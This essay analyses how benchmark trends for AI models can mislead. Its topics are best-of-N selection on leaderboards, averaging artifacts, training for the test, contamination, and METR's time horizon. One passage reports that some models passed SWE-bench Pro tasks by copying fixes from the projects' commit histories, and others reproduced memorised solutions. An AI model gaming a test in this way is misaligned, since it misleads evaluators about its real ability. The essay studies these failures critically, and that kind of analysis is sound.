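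1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/1,000 ≈ 7.5

records. The chart would show seven or eight points, each higher than the last, and leave out more than 990 models that would have revealed a flat cloud.

Luck can produce only limited gains, however. The best of a thousand tries is expected to be only 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and each further tenfold increase in tries adds less than the one before. OpenAI's models rose from 0.4% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a gain far too large to explain this way. Picking the best try matters most when the models' scores are close together, as they often are at the top of a leaderboard.

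### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public leaderboard based on votes. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. Arena then estimates a rating for each model from its wins and losses, allowing for the strength of its opponents. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the contests between them.

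Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model on the Arena and could then publish only the best. They counted 27 private variants tested between January and March 2025 by Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 by Google. Meta's total was 43 when they included the Arena's separate vision leaderboard. They found no private variants from academic laboratories.

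The argument is the same as for the record chart. Each variant's rating is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so some ratings will be too high by luck, and the highest of several is likely to be one of them. Singh and colleagues illustrated how much this might matter by simulating variants with an average rating of 1200. The gain from choosing the highest is about 100 points for 10 variants in their summary, but about 50 points for 20 in the main text. If the ratings are normally distributed, the first figure requires a standard deviation between variants of about 65 points and the second about 27.

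They also ran a small experiment on the real leaderboard. Two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the size of the simulated gain came from a variance the researchers had picked arbitrarily. It estimated that choosing the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that this advantage shrinks to zero as new votes come in. It also pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, and said that any provider was free to test several variants under a policy published in March 2024. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of Singh's co-authors work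 at Cohere, whose models compete on it.

The operators are right about the simulation. The best of N tries depends directly on the spread, so a simulation using a spread that nobody measured can't establish the size of the real effect. Their own figure is also plausible. With about 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error is roughly 6 points, so the best of 50 identical copies would score about 14 points too high on average. But the Aya-Vision ratings had much wider intervals, about 20 points in each direction. If those are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies with the same uncertainty would score about 20 points too high on average. That is more than the gap between the two copies, which had four models ranked between them.

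LMArena also argued that private testing helps companies find their best model, which is what a benchmark is for. This is partly right, because variants can differ in quality as well as luck. Suppose the variants' true ratings have variance τ² and the errors from voting have variance σ². If both are normally distributed, the winner's expected lead over the average variant is

c_N √(τ² + σ²)

where c_N is the expected best of N standard normal draws, such as 1.54 for ten. On average, a share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of this lead is real. If both standard deviations are 10 points, the best of ten variants will appear about 22 points better than average, and 11 of those points will disappear when new users vote.

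New votes on the released model are therefore a good way to correct the part that comes from luck. As of April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still lets providers test several unreleased variants and see the results privately. If a provider then releases one of them, its score counts as preliminary until the model has enough fresh votes. This corrects the leaderboard over time, but not a chart made from launch-day ratings. New votes from the same kind of users also cannot show whether a variant that pleases them is better at anything else.

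### A power law from averaging

Averaging can produce a regular trend even if nobody discards any results. Suppose a model gets k attempts at a problem, and the problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k fail is (1 − p)^k. This chance falls exponentially as k grows, because each further attempt multiplies it by 1 − p.

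Now take a benchmark whose problems have success chances spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

which is very close to the power law 1/k once k is large.

| Attempts | Failure when p = 50% | Failure when p = 10% | Failure when p = 1% | Average over all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 99% | 50% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 39% | 91% | 10% |
| 99 | almost 0 | 0.003% | 37% | 1% |
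| 999 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.004% | 0.1% |

No single problem follows the pattern in the last column. Easy problems are solved within a few attempts, and after k attempts almost all the unsolved problems have a success chance of about 1/k or less. If success chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 1/k of all problems are that hard.

Brown and colleagues (2024) reported a power law of this kind in real language models. When the models make repeated attempts at mathematics problems, the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power of the number of attempts. When failures are rare, this quantity is almost the same as the failure rate. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, re-examined the data for Pythia models on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. The decline was exponential on each problem, as the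 calculation predicts, and followed a power law only when averaged across problems.

They also proved that, under mild conditions, average failure falls as k^(−b) for a large number of attempts k exactly when the density of problems with success chance p is proportional to p^(b−1) near p = 0. An even spread of success chances gives b = 1. If very hard problems are more common, so that the density grows as 1/√p near zero, then b = 1/2, and cutting the failure rate to a tenth takes a hundred times as many attempts.

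The exponent therefore depends on the problems as much as on the model. Suppose someone removes every problem with a success chance below 10% from the evenly spread benchmark, leaving the model's chance on each remaining problem unchanged. The average failure rate after k attempts becomes 0.9^k/(k + 1), which no longer follows a power law. After 99 attempts, it is about 1 in 3 million instead of 1 in 100.

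Schaeffer and colleagues offer two conjectures about why real benchmarks might have the right mix of problems. The first is that designers deliberately include a range of difficulty. The second is that a striking pattern such as a power law attracts more attention than an untidy one. If the second is right, selection and averaging would both contribute to the smooth trends, since researchers would be more likely to publish and discuss averages that happen to look regular.

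The average is still useful for forecasting. If the mix of problems stays the same, the power law gives a good estimate of how many more problems will be solved with further attempts. Knowing where the law comes from can improve the forecast. In tests on artificial data, Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the exponent from the distribution of success chances with about a tenth of the error of the usual straight-line fit. They also suggest, so far only as a hypothesis, that the power law of training loss could have a similar origin, with many parts of the loss declining at different rates and one of them dominating once compute is large.

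### The power law of practice

Psychologists long argued about the same problem. People get faster at a task as they practise it, with large gains at first and smaller ones later. For decades, many researchers described this pattern with a power law, and some built theories of learning to explain that law. Under an alternative, the exponential law, each block of practice removes a fixed percentage of the time a person could still save. Under a power law, that percentage shrinks with practice, so the learning itself slows down.

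Averaging can produce the second pattern from the first. Suppose two people each start one second slower than their best possible time, and each block of practice removes half of the remaining excess for one and a tenth for the other.

| Blocks of practice | Fast learner's excess | Slow learner's excess | Average excess | Reduction in the average from the next block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 s | 1.00 s | 1.00 s | 30% |
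| 1 | 0.50 s | 0.90 s | 0.70 s | 24% |
| 10 | 0.001 s | 0.35 s | 0.17 s | 10% |

In the average, learning appears to slow to a third of its initial rate, although neither person's rate changes. The fast learner soon has nothing left to learn, and changes in the average then come from the slow one. The effect depends on how much their rates differ. If the two rates were 20% and 25%, the reduction in the average would fall only from 22.5% to 21.7% after ten blocks.

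Anderson (1999), whose account of memory predicts power functions, lists several objections that others had raised. R. B. Anderson (a different psychologist) and Ryan Tweney noted in 1997 that averages of exponential curves can fit a power function better than an exponential one. Heathcote and Mewhort pointed out that most fits left out the floor, the time that no amount of practice can remove, and that an exponential with a floor might fit better. The estimated floor of the loss curve caused a similar problem in the dispute over how quickly loss falls with compute.

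In 2000 Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort compared the power law and the exponential law on individual people's data. They found that an exponential usually fitted better, and that averaging across learners pushed the combined curve towards a power law. In *Refining the Law of Practice*, Evans, Brown and colleagues treat the earlier support for the power law as an artifact of such averaging. Both laws assume that improvement is fastest at the start, but some people improve slowly before they speed up. Evans and colleagues found that a delayed exponential, which allows for this slow start, did best in a clear majority of the experimental tasks they examined.

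The averaged curve was smooth and repeatable, and it was a fair description of how a group's average time changes, but it was a mistake to read it as a law about what happens inside each learner. Curves of sensation averaged over observers can be misread in the same way, and so can curves of benchmark accuracy averaged over questions. The S-shape of an accuracy curve may reflect little more than how the benchmark's designers spread the difficulty of the questions.

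### Looking at what the curve leaves out

Researchers can check for selection effects by plotting the excluded benchmarks next to the chosen ones. *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes another dataset of web text, uses criteria like FineWeb's to pick 11 tasks, but it also plots tasks that failed them and evaluates the finished models on a wider set. A stricter approach is to choose the tasks for their content before anyone has seen the scores. Splitting the models into two groups, one for choosing tasks and one for drawing the curve, is less effective because it removes the smoothness that came from luck but still leaves out any task on which all models get worse. The same concern applies to METR's choice of tasks for its time horizon.

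The remedy for charts of record scores is to show every model. Singh and colleagues recommended that the Arena permanently publish the scores of all variants, including private ones, and set a public limit on how many each company can test at once, for instance three. If a chart uses a single line for the leading models, a high percentile, such as Zhang and colleagues' 98% boundary, is safer than the maximum. In a normal distribution, the 98th percentile is about 2.05 standard deviations above the mean whether there are a hundred models or a million, whereas the expected maximum keeps rising as models are added.

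An average curve can also change shape because the group being averaged changes. *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education* describes Chinese pupils whose average accuracy at recognising a musical pitch rose from 65.6% on the first try to 72.7% on the thirtieth. Few pupils practised a pitch that often, so part of the rise could be due to better pupils continuing for longer. The study therefore recalculated the curve using only the 11.8% of practice records that reached thirty tries. AI evaluators can similarly follow a fixed set of models or questions, so that weak models leaving a leaderboard don't raise its average.

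Detecting averaging artifacts requires data on individual questions. In *A Proposal for Scaling the Scaling Laws*, Schellaert, Hamon and colleagues (2024) argue that heavy summarising is a major reason scaling forecasts go wrong, and that researchers should model each test item separately. This requires many attempts at the items that matter most to the shape of the curve. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a hundred attempts have about a 90% chance of producing no success, and the problem will look the same as one the model can never solve.

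## Scores raised by training for the test

Selection and averaging can smooth a curve without any change in the models. Developers can also change a model so that it does better on the test. The curve then reflects a real improvement, though perhaps only on that test.

Training can raise a model's test score through contamination or preparation. Contamination occurs when the training data contain the test's questions or answers and the model remembers them, as a student might after seeing the exam paper in advance. Preparation occurs when developers train the model on the type of task in the test without showing it the actual questions, which is like working through past papers. Contamination is widely considered a fault, but preparation is often deliberate and within the rules.

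Checks for contamination can catch leaked test questions, but they don't detect practice on similar tasks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items for copied passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same content. The test items included those of Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. A model trained on the tasks that pass such a check still gets practice at the kind of work in the test.

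### Older and newer models at equal compute

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025, first posted in July 2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt measured how much preparation had raised scores on MMLU and GSM8K. They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. Around that time, developers began to report practices that amount to preparation, such as adding question-and-answer data to pretraining or choosing the mix of training data that gave the best benchmark scores.

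To compare the two groups at equal compute, they fitted the formula

score = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the score from guessing, C is training compute, and c is the log compute at which scores start to rise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at the same compute. This advantage was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

They then fine-tuned every model, giving each a short period of extra training on the same practice material. For MMLU this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. If the newer models were ahead because they had already trained on similar material, the older ones should catch up.

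| Comparison at equal compute | Gap before equal practice | Gap after, in either direction |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, newer and older models | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K, newer and older models | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
| MMLU, older models with and without practice | 8.6 points | 0.6 points |
| GSM8K, older models with and without practice | 22.3 points | 0.6 points |

The newer models' lead disappeared once all the models had practised. The last two rows come from a check in which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues created a similar gap by giving practice to copies of the older models, which they compared with the originals. The copies' lead was close to the newer models' lead, and it also disappeared once all the models had practised.

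The estimate for GSM8K is less precise than it appears in the table. In a second regression, the newer models' remaining advantage was 0.0 points with a standard error of 3.2, so the data are compatible with a real advantage of up to about 6 points. The standard error for MMLU was only 0.9.

The adjustment also worked less well on harder tests. On MMLU-Pro the newer models' lead fell only from 3.6 to 2.4 points, and on the hardest MATH problems from 1.6 to 1.3. One reason may be that the practice material didn't match these tests. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, while most practice questions had four. When the team cut the MMLU-Pro questions to four options, the lead fell from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer statistically significant.

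### Practice with the format

Equal practice doesn't show what the newer models had learned, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also changed the format of the questions. In the usual MMLU format, the prompt lists four lettered options and the model picks a letter. In a cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator takes the option whose text the model assigns the highest probability. Evaluators normally use the cloze format for ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, and the newer models had no significant advantage on either test in that format. When the same questions were put in the lettered format, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. On MMLU, switching to the cloze format reduced their lead from about 7 points to less than 1.

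This is good evidence against contamination as the main cause. If the newer models had memorised answers to ARC, they should also have done better on ARC in its standard format. It also suggests that the newer models had not learned much more than older models trained with the same compute, but were better at using what they had learned to pick the right letter.

The conclusion is less clear for GSM8K, because there was no comparable change of format. Older models trained on hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems may learn some mathematics. If they do, the newer models' advantage may have been a real difference in mathematical ability, even though older models could match it with fairly little extra training.

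### Jumps that move when models practise

Practice also made the apparent jumps in ability begin at lower compute. Older models stayed near chance on MMLU until about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and then improved quickly. After training on 64,000 practice questions, they began to improve at about 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 23 times less compute. A straight line in log compute then explained 95% of the variation in scores, up from 63%. On GSM8K, training on 320,000 practice problems reduced the compute at which scores began to rise by a factor of about 17.

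The MMLU jump had survived a change of metric, but a small calculation shows how practice could remove it. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions, and on those it manages to pick the right letter with probability f. On the rest it guesses among four options. Then

accuracy = kf + (1 − kf)/4

With invented values for four models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, this gives:

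| Answers known, k | Picks the right letter, f | Accuracy | Accuracy after practice (f = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 25% | 33% |
| 25% | 0% | 25% | 44% |
| 40% | 20% | 31% | 55% |
| 55% | 90% | 62% | 66% |

Knowledge rises steadily throughout, but the unpractised models' scores jump because these models learn to use the format late. The jump reflects a real, quickly acquired ability to answer multiple-choice questions with lettered options.

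Before the extra training, the Qwen1.5 family appears far superior to Pythia and Llama 2, which come from other developers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that all three families followed similar curves once they had received equal practice. Some of the differences that Ruan and his colleagues had summarised as separate capabilities may therefore have been differences in preparation.

### Equal practice on 24 benchmarks

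Those models are now old, but Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) later applied the same idea much more widely in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They tested 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks. Fine-tuning a separate copy of every model on each benchmark's own training questions gave them 1,464 fine-tuned models. Then they checked how similar the model rankings were across benchmarks.

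Their measure of agreement, Kendall's τ, is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that, ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on an average of 88% of model pairs instead of 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The first principal component, which Ruan and his colleagues called general capability, explained 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%.

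Fine-tuning itself might have created this agreement, for example if some models respond better to it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt therefore measured the base models' loss on fresh text from 2025 before any fine-tuning. The models' ranking by loss agreed well with their benchmark ranking after fine-tuning (τ = 0.78). Loss on ordinary text depends little on the format of a test, so this match is evidence that scores after equal practice reflect something the models already had.

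The result is better evidence for a measure of general ability than for measures of specific abilities. After equal practice, commonsense benchmarks agreed slightly more with question-answering benchmarks (0.81) than with each other (0.76). Cronbach and Meehl's approach also requires low correlations between tests of different abilities, and these were harder to find after equal practice. The team had also dropped six benchmarks on which fine-tuning had odd effects, such as failing to help more than a fifth of the models, and including them might weaken the agreement.

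### The climb on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows how contamination can combine with faulty scoring. It consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the project's code, and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers remove unsuitable problems from an earlier collection, and developers widely used it to report progress. The best score rose to 80.9%, including a gain of 6 points in the last six months.

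OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting these scores. OpenAI had audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had serious faults. Most of the faulty problems had tests that rejected correct solutions for lacking details the problem description didn't mention. In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a working fix that used another name would fail. In another, the description mentioned one bug but the tests covered three.

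The audit covered only problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. If nobody could pass those without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6%, and the best score was already 80.9%.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning included details from the project's release notes about when that parameter was introduced. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about the problems. Each model could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for at least some of them. These results show that the models had seen some of the material, but not how many points they gained from it.

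When the two faults occur together, a problem rewards memory instead of skill. If its tests require a name that the problem doesn't mention, a model that remembers the original fix passes where a skilled programmer fails.

They also needn't disturb the curve. Suppose a model solves a share q of the 418 sound problems and passes a share m of the 82 faulty ones. Then

score = 0.836q + 0.164m

In an invented example, q is 90%, m is zero and the score is 75%. The score rises to 81% if q improves to 97%, which means the models have become better programmers. It also rises to 81% if q stays at 90% and m grows to 35%, although the models have then only remembered more. A steady climb of 6 points could therefore come from either cause.

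Epoch AI now marks the benchmark as "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

### The same fault in its replacement

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in four programming languages. Its check had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. Over eight months, the best score on the benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. AI agents working with a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and software engineers who reviewed the same suspicious cases counted 249.

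The best model passed about 587 tasks. By the lower count, only 531 tasks were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones even if it solved every sound one. By the engineers' count, the minimum is 105. Some broken tasks have tests that check only part of what the description asks for, so an incomplete fix counts as correct. Others have tests that reject good fixes. Broken tasks therefore push scores both up and down, and their net effect is unknown.

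Some models also passed without skill or memory by copying solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark for this reason. Testing every model with the same software, as the Center for AI Safety does in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, makes the comparison fairer but doesn't fix the flawed tasks.

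Scores on both benchmarks rose as one would expect of improving models, so these faults were not visible in the trends. People found them by reading the problems, the tests and the models' answers.

### A fresh copy of an old test

Another way to find such problems is to write a second test that should give the same scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their test, GSM1k, has 1,205 new problems written by people, similar to GSM8K's in number of steps and size of answers. Regnault did something similar when he compared two thermometers of the same type.

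The comparison depends on the two tests being equally hard, so the team checked whether they were. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones. Two language models released before GSM8K also each scored about the same on both tests.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop |
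|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 points |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 points |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 89.5% | 89.0% | 0.6 points |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 points |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 points |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 points |

Phi and Mistral models of almost every size scored lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Even the models that scored lower could solve many of the new problems. Phi-2 got half of them right, so memorization explains only a small part of its score.

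A drop of 8 points is much more informative than a rising trend. Scores on GSM8K would have risen over the years whether models were learning arithmetic or remembering answers, so the rise does little to show which happened. A drop is evidence that a model remembered answers, because a model that had learned only arithmetic should do equally well on both tests. For a model that gets about half the problems right, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points, so a gap as large as Yi-6B-Chat's would occur by chance in fewer than one comparison in 10,000. The absence of a drop in GPT-4o is also informative, because the test could have detected one.

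Small gaps for single models are less reliable than the pattern across families, which was more stable when the team used a different prompt. With that prompt, the drop for Llama 3 8B shrank from 5.4 points to 1.3, while the drop for one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro grew from 0.5 to 3.5.

A small gap also doesn't prove that a model's training data were clean. Suppose a model can solve a share q of fresh problems and remembers the answers to a share s of the old ones, whatever their difficulty. Memory helps only on problems it would otherwise get wrong, so

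gap = s(1 − q)

If s is 16%, a model that solves half the fresh problems will show a gap of 8 points, and one that solves 90% will show a gap of 1.6 points. Zhang, Da and colleagues also suspected that a strong model could show little or no drop even if its training data included the test. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and they thought it unlikely that the company had kept the test out of only its largest model's data.

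The drops probably had other causes besides memorization. Models that gave the GSM8K questions a higher probability, a sign of having seen them, tended to drop more, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops even though it gave the questions a fairly low probability. Developers may also have trained on very similar problems, or kept the version of a model that scored best on GSM8K, which is the same kind of selection as privately testing many variants.

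Comparing scores on GSM8K and GSM1k can't detect all preparation, because general practice at school mathematics problems raises both. Each kind of check detects a different cause of a high score.

| Why a model leads | New questions of the same type | Same questions, different format | Equal practice for all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| It remembers the questions | lead shrinks | lead may remain | lead may remain |
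| It has practised the format | lead remains | lead shrinks | lead shrinks |
| It knows more or reasons better | lead remains | lead remains | lead mostly remains |

### When preparation is a real skill

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that preparing every model equally for a test is more practical than trying to prevent preparation, since outsiders can rarely find out what a model has trained on. They don't think developers should stop preparing their models, and they compare the practice with training at altitude, which helped runners at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and it became a normal part of training.

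Preparation can also be what a user wants. A model that has practised fixing thousands of software bugs may be better at fixing bugs in general, and its higher score is then accurate. Whether the gain matters depends on how far it carries over to other work. Practice with lettered options carried over from one multiple-choice test to another, but few people need that skill, and the newer models had almost no advantage when the letters were removed.

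Comparing models after equal practice is fairer for a company that plans to fine-tune a model for its own purposes. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt accept that ordinary tests are better for someone who will use the model without further training. Their method also requires training questions, which many newer benchmarks lack, and access to fine-tuning, which some companies don't readily offer. For those companies' models, fresh private tasks are a more practical check. The concern about training for the test also applies to the public tasks in METR's suite.

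## The exponential growth of METR's time horizon

A benchmark percentage can't rise above 100%, so its growth must eventually slow even if models keep improving. METR avoids this ceiling by reporting results in hours of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Hours form a ratio scale, so it makes sense to say that one horizon is twice as long as another. The best models' time horizons have grown exponentially since 2019. This regularity comes partly from the models and partly from how METR built the scale.

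### From task results to a horizon

METR's current suite has about 230 tasks, which take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. One three-second task is to say which of four files is a shell script. Another, which takes just under an hour, is to write a program that converts data from one format to another. Most of the longer tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

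To find the human times, METR paid skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Where it had no successful attempt, researchers estimated the time. Each model then tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is the same S-curve that Owen fitted to benchmark scores. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. This is a kind of item response model, except that each task's difficulty comes from human times rather than from the models' own results.

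The horizon for any other success rate p follows from the same two parameters:

h_p = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. With a ratio of five, a model with a one-hour horizon would have these chances of success:

| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
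| 5 hours | 20% |

Time horizons are averages over tasks that differ a lot. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The last step is to plot log h against release date and fit a straight line. In the 2025 paper, horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, doubling every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). In January 2026, METR (2026) released a revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with more long tasks. The doubling time now depended heavily on the date at which the fitted line started.

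| Start of the fitted line | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

*METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about the revision, put the time horizon's current growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Growth in Epoch's index also sped up in 2024.

Models released after the 2025 paper are a fair test of its trend, because they weren't used to fit it. A doubling every seven months predicts growth by a factor of 2.4 in nine months. In the nine months after publication, horizons grew about sixfold, according to a post for METR by one of the paper's main authors. So growth continued, but much faster than the fitted trend predicted.

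Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It has since turned to other evidence. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a constrained contest to train a small language model quickly. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced a separate statistical model, MCI, and concluded that capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

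### What makes the line straight

Shashwat Goel, in *How to game the METR plot* (2025), recovered the exponential trend without knowing which tasks any model had solved. He calculated each model's horizon from its overall accuracy, the list of task lengths and a fixed β of 0.7. Goel suspected that the trend came "almost tautologically" from the logistic curve.

An idealised suite shows why overall accuracy is enough. Suppose the tasks range from 1 second to 65,536 seconds, or about 18 hours, with the same number in each doubling of length. That makes 16 doublings, each containing 6.25% of the tasks. If a model completes every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer, then

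h = 2^(16s) seconds

where s is its overall accuracy.

| Overall accuracy | Horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 minutes |
| 62.5% | 17 minutes |
| 75% | 68 minutes |
| 87.5% | 4.6 hours |

Each equal step in accuracy quadruples the horizon. The real suite shows much the same pattern. One commenter on Goel's post noted that o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 66%, 70% and 75% overall. The 9 points between o3 and Opus 4.5 correspond to roughly a threefold difference in horizon.

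A METR employee, replying in a personal capacity, agreed that accuracy and horizon are closely linked but said the logistic curve isn't responsible for the exponential trend. Many other curves also produce one, including a deliberately crude curve the employee fitted for the reply. The employee attributed the trend to task lengths being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and raw scores rising roughly linearly over time. Another commenter had estimated horizons using only the results near each task length, without assuming any overall curve, and found a similar trend with wider uncertainty.

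METR's choice of tasks accounts for part of the exponential trend. The time the tasks take humans spans many orders of magnitude, so equal gains in accuracy produce equal numbers of doublings in the time horizon. Goel adds that METR mostly tests models it expects to advance the frontier, and a chart of record scores can't fall.

But the trend would still have broken if accuracy had stalled for a year or jumped by 30 points. Human time could also have been unrelated to whether models succeed. A calculator, for example, multiplies ten-digit numbers as reliably as two-digit ones, although a person needs much longer for the ten-digit ones, so it would have no meaningful time horizon for multiplication. For the models in the 2025 paper, though, average success fell by about 7 percentage points with each doubling of human time, with an R² of 0.83.

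The short tasks contribute a lot to that figure. When a commenter reran the analysis without tasks shorter than a minute, R² fell to 0.51, but the slope barely changed. A member of the METR team replied that R² falls when the range of task lengths narrows. If every task took 47 minutes, length could explain none of the variation in success. The stable slope is therefore better evidence than the high R² that longer tasks are harder for models.

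### Difficulty and human time

Even if human time predicts success, a task that takes twice as long may not be twice as difficult. Human time may itself grow exponentially with difficulty. An adult might need a second for a multiplication from the times tables, a few minutes for a school algebra problem, and weeks of study for a question from a doctoral exam. Suppose

t = t₀e^(kd)

where d is difficulty, k is a positive constant and t₀ is the time for a task of zero difficulty. If a model's ability rises in a straight line on the same scale as d, its horizon will grow exponentially. The exponential then describes how human times respond to difficulty, and the models' progress is steady.

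In the discussion of Goel's post, a METR researcher defended the use of time by arguing that a task at one level of complexity often consists of several tasks from the level below. For example, getting groceries means driving to the shop, shopping and driving back. This explains why long tasks are hard, but it also supports the objection about the trend's shape. If models climb one level each year, they progress linearly in levels while their time horizons grow exponentially.

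Treating hours as units of ability would also imply, oddly, that the advance from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was greater than the entire advance from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5, because the horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12. Hours are still a sensible unit for someone who pays for work by the hour, but even that person may not get twice the benefit when the horizon doubles. The METR researcher suggested that a doubling might make work on long tasks only about 1.2 times as fast. The user would step in half as often, but each intervention would take longer because the user would have more unfamiliar code to understand.

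### A half-life for AI agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes a mechanism that would give the horizon a meaning of its own. Suppose a task is a long chain of steps, the model fails at each step with probability q, and a single failure ruins the whole task. The chance of completing n steps is (1 − q)^n, so the 50% horizon is

n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − q)

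This is the formula behind the earlier figures of 69 steps at a 1% error rate and 138 at 0.5%. Doubling the horizon then means roughly halving the failure rate. If each minute of human work carries the same risk of failure, success follows

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

and the horizon h is a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance.

Under Ord's model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an AI that completes 80% of one-hour tasks should complete 64% of two-hour tasks. The 80% horizon should also be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR measured Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 15 minutes and its 50% horizon at 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He judged that his curve fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic curve, although his has one adjustable parameter per AI model instead of two.

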